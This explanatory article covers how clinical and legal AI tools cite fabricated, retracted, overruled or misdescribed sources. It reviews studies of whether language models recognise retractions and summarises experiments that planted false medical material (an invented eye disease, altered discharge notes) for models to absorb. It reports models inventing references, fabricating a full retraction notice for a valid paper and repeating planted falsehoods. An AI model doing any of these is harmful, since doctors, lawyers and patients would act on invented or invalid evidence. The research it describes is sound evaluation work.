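# Fabricated, Retracted and Overruled Sources in Clinical and Legal AI Tools

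## What makes a source invalid, and why a tool would use it

Clinical and legal decision support tools are programs that help a professional find and weigh the evidence for a decision. A doctor asks whether a drug is safe for a patient with kidney disease, or a lawyer asks whether Texas courts enforce a certain contract clause, and the tool answers from published research or law. Older products returned a list of documents or a page written by human editors. Many current ones contain a large language model, a program trained on a very large amount of text to predict the next word. The model writes the answer itself, usually with references.

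Some of those references are invalid sources, meaning they should not be used to support the conclusion. They may not exist, they may be fraudulent, they may not say what the answer claims, or a journal may have withdrawn them or a later court rejected them. These problems predate AI, as researchers have long cited retracted papers and lawyers have long cited overruled cases. Both professions have ways of marking such material, but they designed the marks for human readers, and a good part of the problem is that the marks carry over poorly into software.

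### How a tool arrives at an answer

During training, developers adjust billions of internal numbers until the model predicts their collected text well. The trained model contains patterns from that text, including many facts, but no library in which to look anything up. When a user asks for a reference and the model has only its training to draw on, it generates text that looks like one, with a likely author, journal and year. This process usually produces the correct reference for a famous paper, but for an obscure one it may produce a reference that matches no real paper.

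Most professional tools therefore add retrieval. Before the model writes, a search component finds the passages that best match the question in a collection such as medical abstracts or court opinions, and adds them to the model's input. The search typically converts the question and every stored passage into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, then picks the passages whose numbers are closest to the question's. The model uses those passages to write its answer, though it can still mix in what it learned in training.

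In some tools, the model cites a passage as it writes each sentence, while in others, separate software matches the finished sentences to passages. Either way, a citation links a sentence to a document but doesn't mean that anyone has read the document and found the claim there.

### Four ways for a source to be invalid

The crudest failure is the fabricated citation, which refers to something that does not exist. In medicine, *Dead Science Walking* (Chauhan, 2026) cites an audit of surgical information by Sidhu and colleagues, in which roughly a third of the worst-performing models' references were fabricated or unverifiable. The best-known legal example is *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*, a supposed 2018 federal appeals court decision that lawyers cited in *Mata v. Avianca*, the first high-profile sanctions case of this type. Someone can catch a fabricated citation with an existence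 check, which means looking up the item in an authoritative record and confirming that the details match. The details matter because a real case with a similar name, *Varghese v. China Shenghuo Pharmaceutical Holdings* (2008), has nothing to do with the invented one.

Even authoritative legal sources can reproduce a fabricated case. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) reports that after the judge in *Mata* attached the text of the fake *Varghese* opinion to his own order, Westlaw and Lexis, the two main American legal databases, both loaded the full text and added hyperlinks from it to other fake cases. Within a few days, they had replaced the text with an image.

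A source can also be real but no longer valid. In 2021 James Studnicki and colleagues published a study of emergency room visits after abortions with the drug mifepristone, which the publisher, Sage, retracted in February 2024 (Retraction Watch, *Papers used by judge to justify abortion pill suspension retracted*, 2024). In law, *Roe v. Wade* is a real Supreme Court decision that the Court overturned in 2022. Both pass an existence check but fail a status check, which tests whether a journal has retracted the item or a court has overruled, reversed or withdrawn it.

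A fraudulent source that nobody has flagged is harder to catch. Many of the medical examples come from paper mills, businesses that manufacture scientific articles and sell the authorship. *Investigating the impact of trial retractions on the healthcare evidence ecosystem* (Xu, Fan and colleagues, 2025) reports 172 retracted randomised trials that Retraction Watch, a site that tracks retractions, listed as paper-mill products. Each of those trials had a clean record before its retraction. *Pub-Guard-LLM* (Chen, Fu and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that 1.5 to 2 per cent of all papers published in 2022 closely resemble paper-mill output.

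Detecting unflagged fraud requires a trustworthiness assessment, which examines the study itself for signs of fraud or fatal error. Reputation is a poor substitute, since 34 per cent of the retracted articles in the training portion of the collection that Chen and colleagues built had highly ranked metadata, such as well-cited authors or a leading journal. They also noticed that instruction-following language models tended to label every article "not fraudulent" unless the prompt demanded a firm case against the article.

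Law has only a loose counterpart. Courts decide cases on what the parties submit, so a real judgment can rest on a forged document or an invented precedent that went undetected. UNC Law Library mentions at least one judge among those who have cited fake cases, and adds that the public record includes only the instances where someone was caught. Such a ruling looks valid in every database until someone notices the problem.

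Finally, a sound source can be cited for a claim it does not support. A Lexis representative's list of errors for UNC Law Library includes a fictional holding (the legal rule a court is supposed to have laid down) attached to a real case name and citation. A medical example comes from Judge Matthew Kacsmaryk's April 2023 ruling on mifepristone, the *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2023) of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Texas. He wrote that studies show 83 per cent of women report that a medication abortion "changed" them. His footnote cites a single article, whose title describes it as a case study of women's abortion narratives. A percentage of the women who gave those narratives cannot establish a rate for women who take the drug. Language models often make the same sort of leap. Chauhan cites work by Peters and Chin-Yee (2025) in which model-written summaries overgeneralised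 scientific claims in 26 to 73 per cent of cases.

Only a support check, which means comparing the source with the claim, exposes this. A made-up quotation attributed to a real case, such as the one the Seventh Circuit discussed in *D'Ambrosio v. Meta Platforms* (2026), needs the same check, because the case is in the database and a reader has to open it to discover that the words are missing.

| Invalid source | Existence check | Status check | Trustworthiness assessment | Support check |
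|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fabricated paper or case | Fails | Nothing to look up | Nothing to examine | Nothing to read, unless someone supplies a fake text |
| Retracted paper or overruled case | Passes | Fails | May pass | May pass |
| Fraud that no notice records | Passes | Passes | Fails, if the signs are visible | May pass |
| Valid source, misdescribed | Passes | Passes | Passes | Fails |

No check can replace another, because each tests something different, using a different record. A reader who opens a fraudulent trial and confirms that it reports 40 per cent fewer deaths has done the support check properly, but still doesn't know whether the patients existed. A vendor's assurance that every citation links to a real document covers only one of the checks in the table.

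### How journals and courts mark invalidity

A journal withdraws an article by publishing a retraction, a formal notice that readers should no longer rely on it. Many journals follow the Committee on Publication Ethics (COPE), which advises editors. According to Retraction Watch's *New COPE retraction guidelines address paper mills, third parties, and more*, COPE's updated guidelines recommend retraction for any form of misrepresentation, including paper-mill fraud, fictitious authorship and undisclosed use of AI. They also recommend it when nobody can verify who wrote the paper. Journals may also retract articles for honest errors, so a retraction does not by itself imply misconduct.

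While a matter is unresolved, a journal can issue an expression of concern instead of retracting the article. Science Editor's *Committee on Publication Ethics updates retraction guidelines* gives COPE's criteria: credible concerns but inconclusive evidence, an institution that is still investigating or has declined to, authors who cannot immediately supply information the journal has requested, or a breach of policy that nobody can now repair, such as lost data. This is awkward for a tool because the article has not been withdrawn but is not safe to cite without comment.

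Retraction is slow, and retraction notices are often incomplete. In the trials that Xu and colleagues collected, the median time from publication to retraction was 21.3 months, and a quarter took longer than 89.8 months, or about seven and a half years. Journals initiated 85 per cent of the retractions and the trials' authors only 9 per cent. *Identification of retracted publications and completeness of retraction notices in public health* (Bakker and colleagues, 2024) compared notices with a set of criteria for what a notice should contain and found that none met every criterion.

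Courts have no equivalent of the retraction notice. A court overrules an earlier decision in its own opinion, sometimes only by implication, and the earlier text does not change. Lawyers therefore use a citator, a service that shows how later courts have treated a case. The publisher's editors and software collect later decisions that mention the case and classify each by whether it followed the case, distinguished it (held that its rule did not reach the new facts), criticised it or overruled it. They also record what happened to the case on appeal and put a warning signal beside cases with serious negative treatment. The leading American citators are Shepard's, on Lexis, and KeyCite, on Westlaw. Their results differ because people and software compile them. In June 2026, UNC Law Library counted 289 later court citations to *Mata v. Avianca* in Shepard's and 265 in KeyCite.

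A retraction normally covers a whole article, whereas an overruling often covers only one of a case's several rules. In the mifepristone opinion, Judge Kacsmaryk relied on *Citizens to Preserve Overton Park v. Volpe*, a 1971 Supreme Court decision, and added the standard warning that a 1977 case had overruled it "on other grounds". Lawyers may still cite *Overton Park* on the point he needed. A tool that discards every case with a negative signal will produce false rejections, meaning it will refuse valid sources, while a tool that ignores these signals will present overruled rules as current law. A legal tool therefore has to check whether a case is still valid for the particular proposition cited, and a single yes-or-no field for each case can't record that.

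### Why the mark does not reach the model

A model's training data stops at a cut-off date. A model with a cut-off of June 2023 could have learned from the Studnicki study and Judge Kacsmaryk's reliance on it, but not from the journal's expression of concern that August or the retraction six months later. A later cut-off gives only limited help, because most citations to retracted publications in the training data don't mention the retraction. Bakker (2025), in *NISO's Communication of Retractions, Removals and Expressions of Concern (CREC) Recommended Practice*, puts the share that do at about 5 per cent.

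Even with an up-to-date collection, a tool can retrieve a retracted paper, because it ranks passages by how closely they match the question and retraction doesn't change the text of the findings. The retraction notice is often a separate, short document about peer review and data handling, so it matches a clinical question much less closely and may never be retrieved. Chauhan argues that ordinary search selects for relevance to the query, while a sound answer depends on the current state of the evidence behind the claim, and that no system can discount retracted work if the retraction is absent from the text it receives. This argument is based on how the systems work, and tests of actual tools come later, but the mechanism is hard to dispute.

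The remedy is to store each source's status alongside its text, but someone must supply that status in a form software can read. NISO's *Communication of Retractions, Removals, and Expressions of Concern (CREC)* (2024), a recommended practice from the American standards body for publishing and libraries, sets out how publishers should record and share this information. It warns that unclear and inconsistent marking may lead people to keep using invalid papers uncritically. In law, the obstacle is partly commercial. The text of American judgments is public, but Shepard's and KeyCite, which record how later courts have treated those judgments, belong to the companies behind Lexis and Westlaw, and a developer needs a licence to use them.

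A tool can also use a retracted paper because it holds a copy made before the retraction. After Sage retracted the mifepristone papers, a reader who wanted an original had to open the PDF link, change the viewing format and scroll past the notice to the third page, according to Retraction Watch. A file saved in 2022 has no such notice, and neither does the text in a tool's collection if the developer loaded it then and never refreshed it. Other authors also use a retracted paper's findings in reviews, guidelines and judgments that nobody retracts.

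### Retracted trials in reviews and guidelines

The VITALITY study, which Xu and colleagues published in the BMJ in April 2025, measured this last problem in medicine. Systematic reviews gather all the studies on a question, and the team looked for reviews that had pooled data from retracted trials. They followed 82,398 citations forward from 1,330 retracted randomised trials in Retraction Watch's database and found 847 such reviews. About a quarter of the trials, 312, had been pooled in at least one of them. The reviews contained 4,095 affected meta-analyses, the calculations that combine several trials into one estimate. The team reproduced 3,902 of these to within a rounding error, then reran them without the retracted trials.

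After adjustment for overlap between reviews, removing the trials reversed the direction of the effect in 8.4 per cent of the meta-analyses, changed its statistical significance in 16.0 per cent, and changed its size by more than half in 15.7 per cent. Meta-analyses with few trials were the most affected. Estimates of harm reversed more often than estimates of benefit (11.6 against 8.0 per cent), which matters to anyone who asks a tool about side effects.

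Direction and significance both changed in 218 meta-analyses from 68 reviews, and 157 guidelines and similar documents had drawn on those reviews. But the analysis counts a meta-analysis with no trials left as changed, and in 205 of the original 4,095 every trial had been retracted, so a large part of the 218 probably had no evidence left rather than a reversed result. A guideline that cites an affected review also does not necessarily depend on the affected result. For example, a 2006 review compared droperidol and granisetron, two drugs against nausea after surgery. With all 19 trials, the relative risk of nausea was 1.36, a significant difference; with the three that had not been retracted, it was 0.94 and no longer significant. A 2014 anaesthesia guideline cited the review but did not use that result. But it called the safety of anti-nausea drugs well established, partly on the basis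 of "valid meta-analyses", and the review's estimate for dizziness under droperidol came from eight trials, all since retracted.

Of the 847 reviews in the study, 38.3 per cent were published after at least one of their trials had been retracted. A status check on the included trials would have caught those retractions on the day of publication. For the other reviews, the same check would have found no retractions, and only a trustworthiness assessment or another status check years later could have helped. *Beyond retractions*, a commentary on the study, says that formally retracted studies are a small, visible part of the flawed evidence in circulation. A tool that cites a guideline after confirming only that it hasn't been withdrawn has not checked the reviews and trials the guideline relies on.

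### The mifepristone litigation

The same thing happened in a federal court, again without any AI. In November 2022 a group of anti-abortion doctors and organisations sued the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) over its approval of mifepristone. Judge Kacsmaryk of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Texas ruled largely for them on 7 April 2023, citing two papers by Studnicki and colleagues from 2021 and 2022. Press accounts have concentrated on his use of the papers for standing, the requirement that plaintiffs show an injury of their own, but the footnotes to his ruling show that he also used them on the merits. He cited Studnicki's work for the figure that emergency room visits were 53 per cent more likely after drug-induced than after surgical abortion, in reasoning that the drug offered no "meaningful therapeutic benefit". He cited it again to argue that official figures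 understate the drug's harms.

On that day, the papers existed and no journal had marked them. The judge quoted the 2021 paper's emergency room percentages word for word, so the paper supported that quotation at least. But Chris Adkins, a pharmaceutical scientist, doubted the quality of the research and raised his concerns with Sage. He explained in Scientific American's *Flimsy Antiabortion Studies Cited in Case to Ban Mifepristone Are Retracted* that an emergency room visit after an abortion need not be a complication of it, and that enrolment in Medicaid, the public insurance programme whose patients the study followed, had roughly doubled over the period. Sage published an expression of concern about the 2021 paper in August 2023. In February 2024 it retracted both papers and a third by the same team, citing faults in design and analysis, affiliations with anti-abortion groups that the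 authors had not declared as conflicts of interest, and a peer reviewer who belonged to one of those groups.

The papers may not have affected the outcome much. The legal historian Mary Ziegler told Scientific American that the appeals court relied on other testimony, and in June 2024 the Supreme Court held unanimously that the plaintiffs lacked standing, according to Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Alliance for Hippocratic Medicine v. U.S. Food and Drug Administration*. The authors reject the retractions, maintaining that they disclosed their affiliations in the manuscript and that nobody has invalidated a specific finding. Ten researchers sued Sage in 2024, alleging that it applied inconsistent standards because of their views. Retraction Watch's *Lawsuit over retraction of abortion pill papers heads toward arbitration decision* (2026) reported that an arbitration conference was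 set for that September. A status check shows that a journal retracted a paper but not whether it was right to do so, which is a reason for a tool to give the stated grounds along with the word "retracted".

The April 2023 opinion is still in the legal databases, and a tool that retrieves it also retrieves the emergency room figures, which now appear under a federal judge's name. A citator will show what the higher courts did to the ruling, but not that a journal has withdrawn the studies in the footnotes, because citators don't track journals.

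## Testing whether a tool recognises retracted research

A tool may cite a retracted paper without warning for three reasons. The model may never have learned of the retraction, in which case rewording the question won't help and the developer has to supply the information from outside. The model may have learned of it but mention it only when asked, which a developer can address by adding a question about retraction to every request. Or the tool may have access to the retraction record, through the web or a database, but fail to check it, in which case the fault is in the software around the model. All three failures look the same to the user, so telling them apart takes several kinds of experiment, and the published studies separate them only partly.

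### Answers to users who don't ask

*Does ChatGPT Ignore Article Retractions and Other Reliability Concerns?* (Thelwall, Lehtisaari and colleagues, 2025) is the largest test of whether a tool recognises retractions unprompted. The researchers began with 56,705 articles that Retraction Watch or the bibliographic database Scopus had flagged, ranked them by attention in the news, Wikipedia and social media, and kept 217 of the most discussed. Most had a retraction notice. The rest included articles that journals had corrected, replaced or issued an expression of concern about, and a few that only outside critics had questioned. In September 2024 the researchers gave each title and abstract to ChatGPT 4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, and asked it to grade the research from one to four stars, the scale British universities use in their national assessment. They repeated each request 30 times, producing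 6,510 reports.

None of the reports mentioned a retraction, a correction or an ethical problem. Nearly three-quarters of the articles averaged between three stars ("internationally excellent") and four ("world leading"). For the 27 lowest-scoring articles, the reports mostly criticised weak methods or a lack of novelty, and in five cases they described the topic, but never the article, as controversial. The training cut-off does not explain the result, because the model's data ran to October 2023 and only eight of the 217 articles had drawn their first serious criticism after that.

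An accident in the same study is perhaps more informative than the main result. For two further articles, the abstract field contained the retraction notice. The researchers excluded both, but the model had already graded them, at averages of 1.01 and 1.13 stars. So the model used the notice when it was in the input. Two cases prove little, but they suggest that supplying an article's retraction status alongside its text would help.

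Thelwall and colleagues also extracted 61 claims from the retracted articles and asked the model ten times whether each was true. They left out articles whose retraction concerned only duplicate publication or ethics, since the findings of such papers may be sound. Of the 610 answers, 44 per cent were that the claim was true or probably true, 22 per cent that it was partly true or consistent with research, and 1 per cent that it was false. One of the claims rated as true was that *Acinonyx kurteni* is the earliest known cheetah, although the only fossil of that species is a forgery and the journal retracted the paper in 2012. The answers were more cautious on some prominent health topics. Five claims drew a sceptical answer all ten times, and three of those concerned COVID-19.

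A claim can be true even if the paper that made it is unreliable, and the study had no matching claims from sound papers to show how often the model agrees with scientific-sounding statements in general. The grading task has a different weakness, which is that nobody asked the model about retraction. If it did not mention the retractions, it may have had no information about them, or it may have had the information and left it out.

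Other models sometimes mention a retraction without being asked. *AI misuse of retracted literature* (Yao, Gu and colleagues, 2025) collected 93 retracted stem-cell papers from PubMed, the main index of medical research. It turned each paper's conclusion into a question of the form "Which study concludes that...?" and put the questions to ChatGPT-4o, DeepSeek-v3 and Grok 3. ChatGPT drew on the retracted paper in 74 answers and pointed out the retraction in 46 of them, giving the reason and advising caution. Grok used 69 of the papers and flagged 32 as retracted. (These counts are from the study's table. Its text differs slightly, and in one place gives Grok's total as 53.) Chauhan's figure for the same study, 84 of 93 papers, counts every paper that at least one model used, with or without a warning.

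DeepSeek used only one of the retracted papers because it could not find the others. It gave no warning about that one, and it made up a reference in 82 of its 93 answers. A test that counted only unflagged retracted papers would still rank it as the safest of the three tools, with one against 28 for ChatGPT and 37 for Grok.

ChatGPT-4o flagged most of the retractions it encountered, while 4o-mini flagged none. The models were given different tasks, which may partly explain the gap. A question that asks for one particular study leads a tool to look for that study, and the retraction notice is usually on the same web page. ChatGPT's answers to some control questions included links to the articles, so it was probably searching the web at least part of the time. Yao and colleagues could not say whether training or retrieval explained the differences between the models.

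An earlier study by some of the same researchers, Gu and colleagues, used 21 retracted papers on cancer imaging. MIT Technology Review's *AI models are using material from retracted scientific papers* (2025) reports that ChatGPT, running GPT-4o, referred to retracted papers in five cases and advised caution in three. Later literature also cites the study for the claim that ChatGPT used retracted papers without acknowledgement in more than 70 per cent of prompts. That claim is inconsistent with five cases out of 21, so the counts are safer to quote.

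### Asking directly

A researcher can test what a model has learned about retractions by cutting off its web access and asking whether an article has been retracted. *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?* (Thelwall, 2026) did this with 161 articles from the earlier collection, all retracted before October 2023. It tested GPT OSS 120B from OpenAI, Gemma 3 27B from Google and DeepSeek R1 70B, which are open-weight models that anyone can download and run on their own machines. Their training data extended at least nine months past the last retraction. The prompt explained what a retraction is, gave the article's title and abstract, and asked for a yes or no, a reason and the text of any retraction notice.

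GPT OSS recognised 29 of the 161 retractions (18 per cent), Gemma 25 (16 per cent) and DeepSeek 19 (12 per cent). All three recognised the same 14, compared with an average of 0.5 expected by chance, and all three missed 125. The correct answers therefore reflect something in the training data rather than lucky guesses. But the reasons the models gave were usually vague or wrong, and when they named a volume of the journal, it was almost always the wrong one. For a famous paper on superconductivity, Gemma listed data fabrication among the reasons, while the journal's notice had cited doubts about the origin of the materials, the measurements and the processing of the data.

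These were among the most widely discussed retractions in science, so the models' training data was especially likely to cover them. The models probably less often recognise an ordinary retraction, which gets a short notice and no press coverage.

The models may still hold information about some of the other 82 per cent of retractions, and a different prompt might draw it out. Many of the wrong answers explained that the provided text gave no sign of a retraction. In those cases the model seems to have answered from the title and abstract alone. Thelwall leaves open whether the models lacked the information or the prompt failed to draw it out.

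Settling the matter would require giving one model the same papers with and without the direct question, which neither study did. ChatGPT 4o-mini graded the articles without being asked the direct question, while the three open-weight models were asked it but did no grading. Together, the results suggest that a developer cannot rely on simply instructing a model to mention retractions, because even when asked directly, the best of the three open-weight models missed more than four in five.

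### How often an accusation is right

Telling a model to watch for retractions may also lead it to label valid papers as retracted. To measure this risk, Thelwall asked the same question about 34,070 valid articles from eight MDPI journals. Given the title and abstract, the models wrongly labelled an article as retracted 28 times and answered correctly 48,803 times, an error rate of about 0.06 per cent. Given the full text, they made this error 55 times, a rate of 0.11 per cent. In both conditions, about half of the answers were missing or in an unusable format.

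Because retracted papers are rare, even a false-positive rate of 0.06 per cent can make most "retracted" labels wrong. Suppose a model checks 100,000 papers, of which 100 are retracted. If it recognises 18 per cent of the retracted papers, it labels 18 correctly and misses 82. If it also mislabels 0.06 per cent of the 99,900 valid papers, it adds nearly 60 false labels. Of the roughly 78 papers labelled "retracted", only 18, or about a quarter, are retracted.

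The general formula for the share of accusations that are correct is

pr / (pr + (1 − p)f)

where p is the proportion of papers that are retracted, r the proportion of retractions the model recognises, and f the proportion of valid papers it wrongly accuses. The result depends heavily on p. If one paper in ten were retracted, as might happen in a file of papers by an author under investigation, the same model would be right in about 97 per cent of its accusations.

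In this example, the 18 per cent is the rate for GPT OSS alone, while the 0.06 per cent pools all three models. GPT OSS made 40 of the 55 false accusations on full texts, so its own rate on titles and abstracts could be higher than the pooled one, which would make its accusations even less reliable. The 18 per cent also comes from famous cases. If a model recognised 5 per cent of ordinary retractions, fewer than one accusation in ten would be right.

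Some of the false accusations came with convincing detail. For a paper in the journal *Fractal and Fractional*, one model invented a complete retraction notice, attributed it to a different journal, and gave copied text and figures and mathematical errors as the reasons. None of it was true, but a user could discover this only by looking for the notice, and might otherwise discard a valid paper.

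To check whether the models were responding to real faults in these papers, Thelwall asked them whether each article contained "clear errors" in its methods. They answered yes for most articles in every journal, and Gemma did so for at least 97 per cent. A manual check of 30 articles found two where the alleged error was plausible, but both were too complex to settle. A model that finds clear errors in almost every article cannot help decide which papers deserve retraction, so the false accusations probably had little to do with the quality of the work.

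Error rates were much higher when researchers gave chatbots a list of references and asked which were retracted. Retraction Watch's *AI unreliable in identifying retracted research papers, says study* describes an experiment by Konradin Metze and colleagues, published in October 2025, that tested 21 chatbots on 132 publications. Fifty were the most cited retracted papers by Joachim Boldt, a German researcher who has more retractions than anyone else on Retraction Watch's list. Another 50 were Boldt's most cited valid papers, and the remaining 32 were by other people called J. Boldt. On average, the chatbots identified fewer than half of the retracted papers. They wrongly labelled as retracted almost 18 per cent of Boldt's valid papers and about 4.5 per cent of the papers by his namesakes.

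The gap between 18 and 4.5 per cent suggests that the chatbots were partly judging papers by their author. Suspicion of Boldt's papers is reasonable, but it doesn't show whether a particular paper has been retracted. Even the lower figure is some 80 times the rate in Thelwall's experiment. This may be because the namesakes make an unusually hard control group, and because asking a chatbot to pick out the retracted items in a list implies that there are some. In a collection with 1 retraction per 1,000 papers, if a chatbot flagged half of the retracted papers and 4.5 per cent of the valid ones, only about 1 in 90 of the flagged papers would actually be retracted. Yao and colleagues found no valid papers wrongly flagged, but they tested each model on only 20 valid papers, too few to reliably detect an error rate of a few per cent.

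Three months later, Metze's team retested seven of the chatbots with the original prompt and a shorter one, and got different answers. Some papers now fell into a new category of "worth double-checking" or "likely one of the retracted ones". Metze called this hedging useless in practice. Mike Thelwall told Retraction Watch that the experiment copies how a conscientious author might paste in a reference list instead of checking each entry.

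### Tools that could look the retraction up

Most people who search the literature with AI use a product that can retrieve documents, so what the model learned in training matters less. *Performance of AI Tools in Citing Retracted Literature* (Labenbacher, Niederer and colleagues, May 2026) tested the free versions of nine such products between June and September 2025. Six were general chatbots, and three (SciSpace, ScienceOS and Consensus) were tools for researchers. The team chose the ten most cited retracted papers and the five most recently retracted as of 23 May 2025. Thirteen of the 15 were medical.

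For each paper, the researchers asked five questions, each of them twice. They first asked for an overview of the paper's topic and a list of relevant articles, to see whether the retracted paper would turn up without a warning. They then named the paper and asked the tool to summarise it, say whether it had been retracted, and explain why. A tool received credit for a paper only if it handled all five questions correctly.

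| Tool | Papers with all five answers correct (of 15) | Retracted paper in a topic overview, no warning (of 15) | Ratings that changed on repeat (of 75) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT 5 | 8 | 3 | 5 |
| Claude 3.5 | 7 | 6 | 12 |
| ChatGPT 4 | 6 | 3 | 2 |
| Gemini 2.5 | 6 | 3 | 12 |
| Perplexity | 5 | 6 | 17 |
| Microsoft Copilot | 4 | 2 | 8 |
| SciSpace | 0 | 8 | 7 |
| ScienceOS | 0 | 6 | 8 |
| Consensus | 0 | 6 | 19 |

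The scoring that gave the research tools zeros was strict. A tool got no credit for a paper if even one of its five answers was wrong, and phrases such as "heavily criticized" counted as wrong because they don't state that the journal retracted the article. A tool could therefore score zero without missing every retraction. A low figure in the overview column doesn't prove that a tool filters out retracted papers, since it may have picked other articles on the topic. With 15 papers, the difference between eight and six could easily be due to chance. Labenbacher and colleagues acknowledge that the paid versions may do better.

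Labenbacher, Niederer and colleagues (2026) analysed OpenEvidence separately because it is open only to health professionals and covers only medical literature. It did well on topic overviews but poorly at identifying retracted articles. According to the abstract of the accepted manuscript, all five of its answers were correct for 2 of 13 papers. OpenEvidence is the product in the study closest to clinical use, but 13 papers is a small sample for judging it.

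Labenbacher and colleagues could not determine why the research tools did badly, though they suspected databases that do not stay in sync with PubMed and the publishers. *Retractions, AI, and the Risks of Biomedical Misinformation*, from the library of the Memorial Sloan Kettering cancer centre, describes a small test that shows what such a mismatch can look like. The test used a laboratory study of tamoxifen and breast cancer that a journal had retracted on 12 May 2025. PubMed and the publisher's site showed a prominent red warning. SciSpace returned the paper with no warning and offered what appeared to be the original PDF. When the librarians asked its chat function whether the article was retracted, it looked in the paper itself, which was written before the retraction, and replied, "Sorry, this is not discussed in the paper."

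Consensus also showed no warning, but it linked to the publisher's page, where the reader would see one. Elicit, another research tool, had the newer PDF with a retraction stamp on every page, and the word "RETRACTED" appeared throughout the plain-text version. Elicit's summary of the paper still didn't mention the retraction.

In *How should academic retrieval augmented generation (RAG) systems handle retracted works? (II)*, the librarian Aaron Tay tested AI research tools in mid-2025 on two retracted papers from 2020. One was a much-criticised study of mentorship in science, and the other was obscure. Ai2 ScholarQA, a tool from the Allen Institute for AI, flagged the mentorship study's retraction but not the obscure paper's. Tay suspects that it relied on what later papers said about a study, and only a Retraction Watch post and one online comment had discussed the obscure paper's retraction.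 Undermind, a rival tool, flagged the obscure paper but missed the mentorship study. It flagged a retraction only when the title in its records included the word "RETRACTED". The assistant on Scite, a citation database, summarised the mentorship study without a warning, even though Scite's own index marked it as retracted.

Tay also uploaded PDFs and asked for summaries. OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro gave no warning, even when the file had "RETRACTED" stamped across the page. Google's NotebookLM, which answers only from the files a user gives it, often missed the stamp too unless the user asked whether the paper was retracted. With the stamped files, the tools did not need to have learned about the retraction in training to warn the user. These results also qualify the encouraging but accidental finding in Thelwall's first study, where the retraction notice had replaced the abstract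 and the model had little else to grade. In Tay's test, the tools had a whole article to summarise, and the software that extracts text from the PDF may garble or drop the stamp.

Results can improve quickly when a company fixes its software. In June 2025 MIT Technology Review asked four tools questions based on Gu's 21 retracted papers. Consensus referred to 18 of the papers, Ai2 ScholarQA to 17, Perplexity to 11 and Elicit to five, all without noting a retraction. Consensus then began to use retraction data from publishers, Retraction Watch and other sources, and in August it still cited five of the 21. The improvement came from better data about the papers, and nothing in the account suggests that the company retrained a model. The people who compile such data don't regard it as complete. Labenbacher's team tested the July version of Consensus, so the team's result of zero may date from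 before the fix had taken full effect.

### Whether web search solves the problem

However, a model with web search can check for retractions instead of having to remember them, so Thelwall restricts his 2026 conclusion to offline models. In both of Tay's tests, the "deep research" modes of ChatGPT and Gemini, which run many web searches before they write a report, found and mentioned the retraction, including the obscure one. The general chatbots in Labenbacher's study also did better than the research tools, which search less widely.

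A tool with search can recognise a retracted paper only if it runs the search and uses what it finds. ChatGPT 5, the best performer in Labenbacher's study, failed on 7 of 15 papers in a set that included the ten most cited retracted papers. In Tay's test, o3 could search, but it summarised the uploaded paper without looking up its retraction status. Summarising a paper doesn't require a search, so a tool checks only if its developer has made the check automatic or the user asks for it.

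All of the models in these studies date from 2025 or earlier, and their makers have since released much stronger ones. The evidence on newer versions is anecdotal. *When Truth Pays the Disinformation Tax* (McIntosh and Agrawal, October 2026) includes two ChatGPT answers. Asked whether there was any trustworthy research on how soy labels affect taste, ChatGPT named a paper by Brian Wansink, the former Cornell food researcher, as "the most directly relevant". It described the paper as peer-reviewed but didn't mention that the journal had retracted it in April 2017. Asked for a trustworthy article on how the protein TIGIT regulates the immune response, ChatGPT recommended a 2015 paper as the "one authoritative citation" to use. The journal had retracted that paper in July 2024 for falsified data.

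Both retractions were more than two years old, and both questions asked for trustworthy work, which implies leaving out retracted papers. McIntosh and Agrawal don't name the version of ChatGPT, say whether it searched the web, or report how many other questions it answered correctly. Their examples show that the failure still occurred in October 2026, but not how often.

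## Testing how a tool responds to convincing false medical evidence

A tool can look up the notice for a retracted paper, but much false medical material has no notice. It reaches a model as ordinary text, such as a preprint, a line in a patient's notes or a trial abstract returned by a search. Several research groups have planted such material where models would read it, then measured how often the models repeated it.

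### An invented eye condition

In early 2024 Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a medical researcher at the University of Gothenburg, and her team made up a disease called bixonimania, with sore, itchy eyes and pink eyelids supposedly caused by looking at screens. They described it in two blog posts and two preprints, which are papers posted online before peer review. Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake* lists the warning signs they left in the preprints, drawing on a report by Chris Stokel-Walker in Nature ("Scientists invented a fake disease. AI told people it was real"). The lead author's name translates as "lying loser". The papers credited funding to the Galactic Triad and thanked colleagues at the Starship Enterprise, and at least one stated that it was made up.

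By April 2024, Microsoft's Copilot was calling bixonimania "an intriguing and relatively rare condition", Google's Gemini was attributing it to blue light, and ChatGPT was telling users whether their symptoms might match it. Some of these answers responded to questions that named the disease, and a chatbot may accept a name the user supplies. The answers to questions about discoloured eyelids are stronger evidence, because those users had not mentioned bixonimania.

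Osmanovic Thunström wanted to show how material from the web gets into a model's training data. But some of the answers may have come from retrieval instead. The chatbots were repeating claims about the disease within a few months of the first posts, which is quick for training, and Copilot was part of the Bing search engine. As with the retraction tests, the user sees the same answer either way.

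The hoax also fooled some scientists. According to *‘Bixonimania’ Is a Fake Disease*, three researchers at a medical institute in India cited the preprints as legitimate sources in an article in Cureus, a peer-reviewed journal. The journal retracted the article once the hoax came out. The preprint server removed both preprints in April 2026. For the two years before then, they would have passed an existence check and a status check, and they did support what the chatbots claimed. Only a trustworthiness assessment would have caught them, and in this case reading the acknowledgements would have been enough.

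### False advice in hospital notes

Bixonimania was a single case, and nobody counted how often the chatbots got it right. Mahmud Omar and colleagues at Mount Sinai in New York ran a much larger test, which The Lancet Digital Health published in February 2026. Mount Sinai's *Can Medical AI Lie?* lists their three kinds of material: real hospital discharge summaries with one fabricated recommendation added, common health myths from Reddit, and 300 short clinical scenarios written by physicians. They gave the models each claim once in neutral wording and ten times with a named logical fallacy, according to HealthExec's *Large-language AI models aren’t immune to medical misinformation*. The journal's commentary gives 20 models and 3.4 million prompts, while the Mount Sinai press release gives nine models and more than a million.

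The models accepted about 32 per cent of the false claims overall and about 46 per cent of those in discharge notes. They accepted false claims in social media posts less often, according to Reuters' *Medical misinformation more likely to fool AI if source appears legitimate* (2026). One altered note advised patients with bleeding from an inflamed oesophagus to drink cold milk, and several models treated this as ordinary guidance.

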